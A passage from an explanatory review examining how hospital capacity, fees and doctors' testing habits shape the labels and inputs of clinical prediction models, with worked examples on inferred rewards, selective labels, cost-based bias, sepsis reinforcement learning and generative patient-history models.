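r = b + w · m − k · f

The new term f is 1 when the ward is crowded and 0 when it is quiet, and k is how much crowding puts the doctor off. With β again set to 1, the admission rates give the value of r:

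| Payment (m) | Ward | Patients admitted | Inferred reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | Quiet | 88% | 2 |
| 1 | Crowded | 27% | −1 |

Doubling the payment raises r by 1, so w is 1. Crowding lowers r by 2, so k is 2. That leaves b at 0, so the doctor sees no benefit in admitting these patients. Data from quiet days at the lower payment alone could not have distinguished this doctor from one who ignores money and sees a benefit of 1.

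The calculation works only if the patients are alike in all three conditions and the doctor's goals stay the same. If a fee rose because patients were getting sicker, the effects of need and payment would again be hard to separate. Clemens and Gottlieb studied a more useful case, the merger of Medicare's payment areas, which changed fees abruptly for reasons that had little to do with illness.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, when decisions affect what happens later, observing a person in two environments can be enough to identify their rewards up to a constant, provided the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. If discharge frees a needed bed in one hospital but not in another, researchers can tell a doctor who likes discharging patients from one who wants the bed. A fee, by contrast, changes the reward itself, so the developer has to record it and assume how it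 enters the doctor's goal, as in the equation.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which environments are most worth observing an expert in. Their method first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then selects the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for good decisions elsewhere. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

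To see how doctors respond to a full ward without deliberately filling one, researchers could choose which past periods to study or show doctors the same written case with different numbers of free beds. Villin and colleagues' guarantees assume that the expert follows the exponential formula with a known β. If the expert falls short of this, the possible error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

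Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies, because watching an irrational person in more situations doesn't necessarily separate their goals from their mistakes. A doctor who does more of a procedure after its fee rises may want the money, or may have come to believe that a well-paid procedure must be valuable. For some purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust point out that researchers can sometimes predict behaviour under new conditions without knowing the full reward. A developer who wants to remove a fee's effect mainly needs to know how decisions change with the fee, whatever the doctor's motive. But b would still be the benefit as the doctor sees it, including any mistaken belief or local habit.

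### What consensus can reveal

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used agreement among clinicians to decide which decisions were mistakes. They applied reward inference to records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units between 2008 and 2019, covering 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the patients' conditions into 200 groups using vital signs and laboratory tests, but not free beds or staffing.

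The researchers inferred a reward from all the clinicians' decisions and treated it as their consensus. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones under this reward. In the main analysis, they removed the half of the patients whose treatment departed most from the consensus and inferred a new reward from the rest. The new reward favoured different treatments in some conditions.

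Bovenzi and colleagues interpret this as an improvement, but much of their evidence tests the inferred reward against that same reward. Patients whose treatment scored badly also tended to end up in conditions that had low values under the reward. The researchers also report that Black patients stood to gain more than White patients from consensus treatment, as measured by the same reward. The paper's introduction reports this result for the sepsis patients, but its results section reports it for those with low blood pressure.

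Deaths in hospital provide a more independent check. The researchers found no significant association between removal from the data and death in either group (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). The removed decisions may still have been harmful, because death is a crude measure and the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. But the study gives little reason to think that following the consensus would have saved lives.

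Removing unusual decisions makes sense if most clinicians are right. At hospital B, doctors sent home 80% of low-need patients and admitted the other 20% unnecessarily. If a developer removed the half of these records that departed most from the consensus, all the unnecessary admissions would be removed. At hospital A, doctors admitted 60% of the same kind of patients, so the same procedure would remove every record of a patient being sent home and leave only unnecessary admissions.

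Removing outliers therefore cannot expose a distortion that most clinicians share. Comparing the two hospitals would at least show that something other than need affects admission, but Bovenzi and colleagues studied only one hospital. They also acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus on good care. A developer could discover that hospital A's extra admissions achieve nothing only by keeping the records of the patients who went home and finding out what happened to them.

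## Does predicting outcomes instead of decisions avoid the problem?

A developer can leave doctors' decisions out of the label and train a model to predict what happens to patients: whether they have a disease, how likely they are to die, or how much their care will cost. A hospital could then offer beds, tests or extra nursing to the patients with the highest predictions. If hospital A admits someone only because a bed is free, the model no longer learns from that admission that similar patients belong in hospital.

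Supply can still shape the outcome the model learns to predict. A disease enters the record only if the patient reaches a doctor and the doctor looks for it, and the cost of a patient's care depends on how much care local doctors provide.

### Recorded disease

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, discuss models that predict strokes. The label in such a model is a recorded stroke, so it also reflects who seeks care and whom doctors test. Leaving wrong diagnoses aside:

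P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care, given a stroke) × P(diagnosis, given a stroke and a visit)

Suppose two men each have a 2% chance of a stroke next year. One lives near a hospital with a scanner. If he has a stroke, there is a 90% chance he will go there and then a 90% chance the doctors will diagnose it. For the other man, who lives far from any hospital, the chances are 60% and 70%. Their chances of a recorded stroke are about 1.6% and 0.8%, so a model that predicted the records perfectly would rate the first man's risk about twice as high. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that such measurement errors can lead models to reproduce and even magnify doctors' mistakes.

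Doctors record more disease in comparable people in regions where they test more. In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (2010), Song, Skinner and colleagues followed 51,914 Medicare patients who moved between 2001 and 2003. They sorted regions into fifths by how intensively local doctors and hospitals treated people near the end of life. Patients who started in the least intensive fifth had similar numbers of serious chronic diagnoses before moving, whether they moved to a more intensive region (0.55 per person) or within that fifth (0.59). Over the following years, the average number of diagnoses rose by 100.8% among those who moved to a more intensive region and 61.7% among those who moved within the fifth.

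Both groups gained diagnoses because patients age and fall ill wherever they live, but that doesn't explain why one group gained so many more. The comparison is weaker for people who started in the most intensive regions, because those who left these regions already had fewer diagnoses than those who moved among them. Still, the overall result agrees with what Finkelstein and colleagues later found about recorded illness.

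A diagnosis may also indicate milder illness in a region that tests more. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes a 2011 study by Gilbert Welch and colleagues, who found more diagnoses where patients saw more doctors and had more tests. They suggest that the typical diagnosed patient in such a region is less sick. A model trained on records from all regions would equate these patients with sicker patients who have the same diagnosis elsewhere.

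### Cost

Many American health systems use predicted cost to decide who gets extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex illnesses. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The product used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically selected the 3% of patients with the highest predicted spending for the extra help.

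The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

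In his lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) describes this as a difference between true need, Y\*, and the label that stands in for it, Ỹ. The label can be right on average (E[Ỹ] = E[Y\*]) and still be too low for one group and too high for another. Checking the model's average error or how well it predicts Ỹ would not reveal this.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination as possible causes. Some of these reduce what patients ask for rather than what doctors offer, so the gap doesn't measure supply alone. But the provider also seems to matter. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive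 care.

To see how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
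| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected under the new label accounted for less of the total spending but more of the illness. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original product's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect a better label to achieve the same increase, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

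The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. However, the count of chronic conditions comes from recorded diagnoses. If Black patients are also less likely to be diagnosed when they are ill, the new label still understates their need, and the 84% figure overstates how much of the problem it solved.

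### Checking the records against blood tests

Measuring what recorded diagnoses miss requires a group of people who all had the same test, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. UK Biobank, a large British research project, took blood from everyone who enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 19% had no recorded diagnosis of diabetes or treatment for it. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. Five years later, doctors had recorded the condition in 81% of the missed diabetes cases, but in only 31% of the missed anaemia cases.

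Some of these omissions may be good medicine, since a doctor can reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, and a single abnormal result may not last. Of the participants with anaemia who still had no record of it when the project retested them a few years later, only 26% remained in the disease range. But judgement about borderline values doesn't explain all the omissions. When people with missed anaemia had two abnormal results in ordinary care at least 90 days apart, doctors recorded the condition within a year of the second result in only 24% of cases.

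The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. One model learned to predict recorded diagnoses and another learned to predict the blood results, both using the same information from before enrolment, including age, prescriptions and contacts with doctors. When the researchers "tested" the 10% of people each model ranked highest, the model trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of reduced kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia than the model trained on blood results. For anaemia, it needed 15 tests to find one case, compared with 11 for the other model and 33 for testing at random.

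Some of this difference comes from who was in the training data rather than from the label. The model trained on blood results used only people without a diagnosis, the group in which both models had to find cases, while the other was trained on everyone. Jeong and colleagues also trained a model on everyone, using a label that counted either a diagnosis or an abnormal blood result. The model trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than this one, which is a better estimate of the label's effect. The gap between the first two models grew when the researchers counted only more severe cases, reaching 48% for clearly low haemoglobin, so the missing cases were not just borderline ones.

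For diabetes, the whole gap came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases. The model trained on blood results found 89%, but it selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing. Part of the difference may come from the test, which can give higher results in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar. By contrast, doctors were more likely to record anaemia in non-white people and in those from the poorest areas, so developers can't assume that recorded diagnoses always understate illness in disadvantaged groups.

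Developers often check a model by waiting to see whether the people it flags are later diagnosed. Among the models compared for anaemia, the one trained to predict diagnoses over the next five years did best on this check but was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

Jeong and colleagues didn't measure how many doctors or appointments were available, so they can't tell how much of the unrecorded disease is due to supply. But their results show that whether disease is recorded depends partly on contact with care. Among people without a record of anaemia or reduced kidney function, those who had the relevant test in the year before enrolment were more likely to be diagnosed afterwards.

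### Selective labels

Some conditions can be confirmed only by a test that is too risky or expensive for everyone. To look for a blocked heart artery, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels, a procedure called catheterisation. The result is a selective label, because the outcome is known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. In this invented example, 2,000 people arrive with chest pain and have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity:

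| ECG | Patients | Tested | Blockages among the tested | Not tested | Blockages among the untested (not in the records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 950 | 30 (3%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 600 | 240 (40%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |

Blockages are five times as common among patients with an abnormal ECG (300 versus 60). But doctors test someone with a normal ECG only when something else worries them, such as severe pain or a blood result, so most of the few they test have a blockage. A model trained on the tested patients, with only the ECG as input, would learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk. Among the untested patients, for whom the hospital most needs a prediction, a normal ECG means a lower risk.

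The developer could instead count every untested patient as healthy. The estimated risks would then be 3% for a normal ECG and 24% for an abnormal one, when the true figures are 6% and 30%. This puts the two groups back in the right order but misses half of the blockages in patients with a normal ECG, whom doctors rarely test.

Capacity affects the labels too. If the hospital could do more procedures and tested 300 of the patients with normal ECGs, it might find 45 blockages. The recorded blockage rate for these patients would then drop from 60% to 15% with no change in anyone's health. Doctors also make mistakes about whom to test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found both over-testing and under-testing for heart attacks at the same time.

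Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, work out when this reversal happens. They consider a form of disease that the ECG can't show, present in a share π of patients whatever their ECG looks like. For patients with ECG x, a(x) is the chance that doctors test someone who has the hidden disease, and b(x) is the chance that they test someone who doesn't. Among the tested patients, the odds of hidden disease are:

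[π / (1 − π)] × [a(x) / b(x)]

Suppose that 5% of patients have the hidden disease, regardless of what their ECGs show, and that doctors test 90% of them because of their symptoms. Among patients without the disease, doctors test 5% of those with normal ECGs and 60% of those with abnormal ECGs. Then 49% of the tested patients with normal ECGs will have the disease, compared with 7% of the tested patients with abnormal ECGs. The ECG will seem to be a strong predictor of the disease among tested patients, even though it contains no information about it.

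In simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and enough of the disease was invisible to the model. A common correction for selective testing gives some patients more weight in training. It failed when the weights depended only on the ECG and worked when they also reflected the other signs doctors had used, but a hospital's records may not contain those signs.

Schubert and colleagues looked for the same effect in data from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Using patients who had undergone catheterisation, they trained three models to predict from the ECG who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. In that group, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers also tested whether the same scores predicted major cardiac events within 30 days among 65,854 visits without catheterisation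 or a stress test. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

They also trained models on Chinese patients who had all undergone catheterisation, using a different diagnosis as the label each time. The models' performance on the untested patients varied widely with the label. A model trained to detect a fully or almost fully blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Cardiac events followed 34.3% of visits in the tenth that this second model scored lowest and 5.7% in the tenth it scored highest.

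The contrast between the two diagnoses fits the theory well, but other causes may have contributed. The outcome differed between the two groups, and a cardiac event is not the same as a missed blockage. A stent or bypass is also a doctor's decision, so the label for the first three models was supply-driven as well as selective. Doctors may avoid invasive procedures in very frail patients, so a model trained on stents would rate these patients low-risk even though they would still have many cardiac events. A third diagnosis fits the theory less neatly, because heart attacks of a type that can leave the ECG normal also made a useful label, with an AUC of 0.680.

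### When a decision determines who survives

Predicting death doesn't avoid these problems entirely, because death can also depend on a decision. Almost every death is recorded, whether or not a doctor ordered a test. But after a cardiac arrest, many patients remain unconscious on life support, and doctors and families decide whether to continue it. If they stop, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. These decisions vary between doctors and hospitals.

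Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one American centre. For 1,429 of them, more than half, no one could know how they would have fared with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. A developer who labelled all of these deaths as failures to recover would largely train the model to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Doctors who trusted its predictions might then withdraw treatment from similar patients, and those deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

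Leaving these patients out creates a different problem. A model trained only on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, most of whom recovered, gave the excluded patients fairly high chances of recovery. Several experts had reviewed each excluded case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive. On average, the model's predictions differed from the experts' mean estimate by 41 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues trained a second model to agree closely with the experts, the difference shrank to 5 points.

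On patients with known outcomes, the two models had almost the same AUC, 0.882 and 0.884, so the usual test would not have separated them. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.116 for the first model and 0.407 for the second. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25. The second model's agreement with the experts therefore came with badly wrong probabilities for patients whose recovery doctors could observe.

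Nobody can say which model was more accurate for the 1,429 patients. The experts didn't know the right answers either, and if their profession is too pessimistic about such patients, their estimates probably are too.

### Which outcomes depend least on supply?

Supply affects a measurement least when researchers take it from everyone on a fixed schedule, as UK Biobank did with blood samples. Screening programmes can provide similar measurements for the people who attend. But such measurements exist for few conditions, and volunteers may be unusual. UK Biobank's participants are healthier and better off than the British population. It is also hard to tell from an abnormal value how much pain or disability a person has, or whether treatment would help.

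Deaths from any cause are the next least dependent on supply, provided that doctors rarely decide when the patient dies. They need no diagnosis and can be counted the same way everywhere. But most care isn't meant to prevent death in the near future, so a model trained on deaths would assign no value to a hip replacement that lets someone walk again. Recorded diagnoses depend more on supply because someone has to look for the disease. Total cost depends on it most directly because it adds up the care that doctors chose to provide.

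Even a perfect record of deaths reflects the treatment patients received. Suppose patients in two towns have the same illness, which kills 20% of them without hospital care and 5% with it. The first town has enough beds for all its patients and the second has none. A model whose inputs distinguish the towns will correctly predict a 5% risk in the first and a 20% risk in the second. If a health service then moved beds to wherever predicted risk was highest, it would take them from patients whose risk was low only because they had beds.

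A high risk does not imply a large benefit, either. A patient with advanced cancer may have a 90% chance of dying within a year whether or not a doctor admits him, while admission cuts another patient's risk from 20% to 5%. A model trained to predict deaths would rank the first patient higher, although only the second needs the bed. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. To test that assumption, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same patients under a different decision.

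## What have models trained on clinical records been shown to learn?

Whichever label a developer chooses, a clinical model's inputs also depend on doctors' decisions. A blood result is in the record only because someone ordered the test. A model that predicts deaths accurately may be relying on signs of how ill the patients are, or on signs that their doctors were already worried.

### When the order matters more than the result

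Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared these two sources of information using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They used 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict which patients would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival regardless of the result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had a test ordered were usually less likely to survive. The 22 exceptions included cholesterol tests, which these hospitals typically did at routine check-ups.

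The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of the 174 tests where either the result or the timing helped. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom see patients at 4 am unless the patients are seriously ill.

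Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one kind of test in each. A model with hundreds of results might depend less on timing. Their data also date from 2001 to 2006, but the problem persists. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

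The same review notes that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. Where staff do this for everyone, an early test reveals little about any one patient, so a model that learned elsewhere to treat it as a warning would raise false alarms. A rule change can also make a record less informative within one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of managers who start requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A missing tick could be informative about the patient before the rule but might not be afterwards.

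Developers now often use such patterns on purpose. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) describes recent models that learn from which measurements are present or missing, and notes that hospitals' test-ordering policies can differ.

### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict without any test results at all. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their model received basic facts about the patient and the admission, and a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first day, such as heart tracings, blood tests and drugs. It had no vital signs, laboratory values or doctors' notes. The researchers compared its AUC with the best published results from models that used full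 records:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model with only charges and no test results ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the model with full records. That is more than twice as many errors, although the two AUCs look close.

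The comparison is also indirect, because the published models came from another study, of 216,221 patients at two hospitals. Its developers tuned the models separately for each hospital and gave them a full 24 hours of data. The charges model used only charges up to midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm contributed half an hour of data. These differences probably put the charges model at a disadvantage, but the patients also differed, which could have moved the AUC in either direction.

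The AUC of 0.89 doesn't come entirely from what doctors did. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that age, other basic facts and details of the admission accounted for most of the accuracy. A list of charges also contains information about disease, since a patient who receives heparin, a water tablet and two tests for heart damage probably has a heart problem. The study shows that a high AUC is weak evidence that a model has learned something doctors don't know, but it can't show how much a model with full records relies on doctors' behaviour.

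A model that learns from doctors' orders can be misled when a doctor's suspicion turns out to be wrong. If a doctor orders a scan for a dangerous blood clot and the scan is normal, the doctor stops worrying, but the model may continue to rate the patient as high-risk. An order can also mean different things for different patients. This may be why, in one study, a model trained on all admissions predicted outcomes after heart attacks less accurately than one trained only on patients with heart attacks.

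### Before the doctor reacts

Researchers can test a model's reliance on clinicians more directly by checking the predictions it makes before clinicians act. Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, supplies a model that warns of sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two evaluations of it. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

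An updated version did far better in an evaluation published in 2026. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The newer model therefore seems to have depended little on these orders. Yang and colleagues warn against treating either drop in performance as the exact contribution of clinicians' judgement, because leaving out later predictions also changes which patients and moments remain. Staff may also have been worried before the first order and taken the patient's temperature more often.

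A model that relies on clinicians' behaviour can still be useful. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) mentions CONCERN, a warning system that predicts deterioration from the pattern of nurses' record-keeping and has been tested in a randomised trial at several sites. Such a system can alert doctors to a nurse's concern, but only if enough nurses are on duty to make the extra checks it relies on.

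### Can analysis separate illness from care?

Shahin and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, no analysis of ordinary records alone can establish whether a model has learned biology that holds at every hospital. One of the two approaches they consider is to divide the information in a laboratory test into a part due to its value and a part due to the decision to order it. This fails because the records don't contain the values untested patients would have had. Analysts often fill these gaps with a code such as −1, so the column of values also reveals who was tested.

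The other way to test what a model has learned is to compare hospitals. This assumes that disease works the same way everywhere while practice varies. In an invented example, severe illness kills 30% of patients and mild illness kills 2% at both hospitals. Among patients whose records look the same to a model, half are severely ill at one hospital and a fifth at the other, so their death rates are 16% and 7.6% even though the disease is identical. The same two rates would appear if patients at both hospitals were equally ill and the disease were deadlier at one of them. Equal rates could also result from two differences that cancel out, such as sicker patients at one hospital and a deadlier disease at the other. Comparing hospitals can therefore provide evidence against a set of assumptions about what the model has learned, but it can't prove that the model has learned biology.

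Tests that every patient receives can solve the problem under strict conditions. For instance, one test would be enough if it captured everything about the illness that affects the outcome and every hospital measured it the same way. UK Biobank avoids selective ordering by taking blood samples from all participants, but a single blood value rarely captures that much.

*ClinVerse* (2026) presents another approach, a simulated clinic for training diagnostic AI in which a separate model invents plausible results for tests that the real doctors never ordered. The AI then can't use a missing result as a clue to what the doctors thought. But nobody can check the invented results against the patients' true values, because the hospital never measured them.

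### Recommending what doctors usually order

Some systems learn from doctors' past orders to recommend new ones. In *OrderRex* (2016), Chen, Podchiyska and Altman built a recommender, modelled on those of Netflix and Amazon, from a year of hospital records covering more than 18,000 patients. It counted which orders, results and diagnoses tended to occur together. The developers scored it on how well it used information from early in the visit to predict patients' outcomes and the orders doctors placed at admission. The main worry about the system appears in the title of a talk on it, "Wisdom of the Crowd or Tyranny of the Mob?" (Stanford seminar notice, 2015).

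Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, applied a neural network to the same task, using the records of 57,624 patients at Stanford's hospital. They trained it on entries from before 2011 and tested it on those from after 2011. At each point in a patient's stay, it predicted which of 1,639 possible orders a doctor would place within the next day, with an AUC of 0.90. The researchers compared it with order sets, the checklists that hospital committees write for situations such as admission for pneumonia. Doctors went on to order 32% of the items ClinicNet suggested and 15% of those in the order sets. Each method covered just under half of what doctors ordered.

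Wang and colleagues suggest that a list with many unused items could lead to unnecessary tests. But their score counts an item as correct whenever a doctor ordered it, whether or not it helped. Suppose doctors order a daily blood test for 80 out of 100 patients and only 20 benefit. A system that suggested the test for all 80 would get a perfect score, while one that suggested it only for the 20 who benefit would be penalised for leaving out the 60 unnecessary tests.

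The developers acknowledge that doctors make mistakes, so past orders aren't a reliable standard of good care. They considered having experts review the decisions or using patients' outcomes, but judged this largely infeasible with so much data. Learning only from better clinicians might improve the suggestions, but a score based on agreement with clinicians still couldn't show that patients benefited. The same objection applies to *Deep into Laboratory*, which presents a recommender trained on past test orders as a way to reduce both overuse and underuse.

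More recent work has begun to use a different standard, outside medical evidence. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes software that compares every item in a hospital's order sets with that evidence and proposes changes for experts to check. The software could identify a test that doctors order out of habit, if someone has studied whether the test helps.

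### Learning doses for sepsis

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid copying doctors altogether. Developers reward the algorithm when a patient survives and let it search for the sequence of treatments that earns the most reward. The best-known medical example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues presented in 2018. It learned from intensive care records what doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure to give patients with sepsis.

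Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, studied how such systems can go wrong in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They used records of 19,275 patients with sepsis to train algorithms that chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received intensive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithms rated minimal treatment above intensive treatment, which had known poor results.

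A hospital could not safely try such a policy to find out how good it is, so researchers estimate its value from old records. One common method, called importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight:

w = Π_t [π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)]

Here s_t is the patient's condition at step t, and a_t is the treatment the doctor gave. π_e is the probability that the new policy would have chosen that treatment, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. Π_t multiplies the ratios for all the steps together. If the new policy allows only one treatment at each step, the weight is zero for any patient whose doctor gave a different treatment even once.

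Few patients' histories match the new policy at every step. Patients in the data had an average of 13 steps. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, the chance of a complete match would be one in 8,192. Only about two of the 19,275 patients would count toward the estimate, which would depend almost entirely on whether those two lived.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the simplest estimates varied by far more than the whole range of possible values. Estimates from a simulated model of the patients were steadier but far too optimistic, implying that the learned policy would prevent every death. More refined methods gave believable averages but could not clearly distinguish among the learned policy, the doctors' own policy, random treatment and no treatment.

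The recommendations were also unstable. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups before training, using a method that starts from a random guess. When they repeated the process with new guesses, the recommended treatment matched the original one only 26% of the time.

Records from more patients would not remove confounders. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain everything that affected both treatment and survival. Crowding could be one such influence. In the study of newborn intensive care, the smallest babies died more often when fewer beds were free. If nurses on a busy ward also give fluids later, an algorithm trained on records that omit the crowding will attribute all of the extra deaths to late fluids.

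### Simulating whole medical histories

Since 2025, the largest models of patient records have generated a patient's future one event at a time, as world models do. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), by Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, describes Comet, a family of models trained on Epic's Cosmos database. The training and test data covered 118 million patients and 115 billion events, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, billed procedures and visits.

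Comet estimates a risk by generating many possible futures from a patient's history. If a disease appears in 3 out of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 5%. The researchers tested the models on 78 tasks, including predicting strokes, kidney disease, the number of visits in the next year and the length of a hospital stay. The largest model generally matched or outperformed models built for each task. For readmission within 30 days, its AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model.

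Many of these targets, such as the number of visits, are decisions or depend on them. Another test covered 18 liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diagnoses. For most of them, Comet estimated a risk of at least 10% for more than a quarter of the affected patients weeks before the diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues say this test can't show whether the predictions reflected early signs of the disease or signs that doctors were already investigating it.

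The Comet paper does not report testing whether the model's predictions depend on capacity or payment. The model's vocabulary has no entries for free beds, staffing, the insurer or the name of the hospital. It might still learn local practice from the tests and procedures in a patient's history, as in the invented example of hospitals A and B. The developers held back a random tenth of the patients for testing, so the test patients came from the same health systems and years as the training patients. If Comet had learned that patients with certain patterns of billing go to hospital more often because beds are plentiful, predictions based on this would have scored as accurate in the test.

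The researchers did not report accuracy for separate groups of patients either. They did not address questions such as what would happen if a patient started a drug today, which they leave to future work. The review *Medical world models* mentions newer systems that infer a patient's changing condition from care records, including EHRWorld and ChronoMedicalWorld. The review also repeats the warning from Agniel and colleagues that whether and when a test was done can matter more than its result.

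### Is there evidence of reliance on supply?

There is strong evidence that models can use clinicians' behaviour. Agniel et al. and Beaulieu-Jones et al. showed that orders and charges alone can predict outcomes well, although neither tested whether a model with the full record relies on them. The early Epic sepsis model is the clearest commercial example of such reliance, since it predicted no better than chance once researchers excluded the period after doctors had begun to react. OrderRex and ClinicNet are designed to reproduce clinicians' behaviour.

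None of these studies shows that a model relies on supply. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 am has usually seen a sick patient, so the order reflects the patient's need as well as how the hospital works. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure beds, staffing or fees and relate them to the model's predictions, which none of these studies did. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues gave their model each patient's type of insurance, but they did not separate its effect from that of age, sex, race and marital status. The closest evidence is the Montreal model that predicted too many admissions for 2022, but Dave and colleagues had no measure of capacity either.

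Researchers could use a hospital's daily bed counts to test directly whether bed supply affects what a model learns. They would train one copy of the model on records from days when many beds were free and another on records from days when few were, then give both copies the same patients. Patients who arrive on quiet and busy days within the same month should be about equally ill, as the newborns in California nearly were. If the copy trained on quiet days consistently predicted more admissions, bed supply would most likely be the cause.

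## Do large language models recommend supply-driven care?

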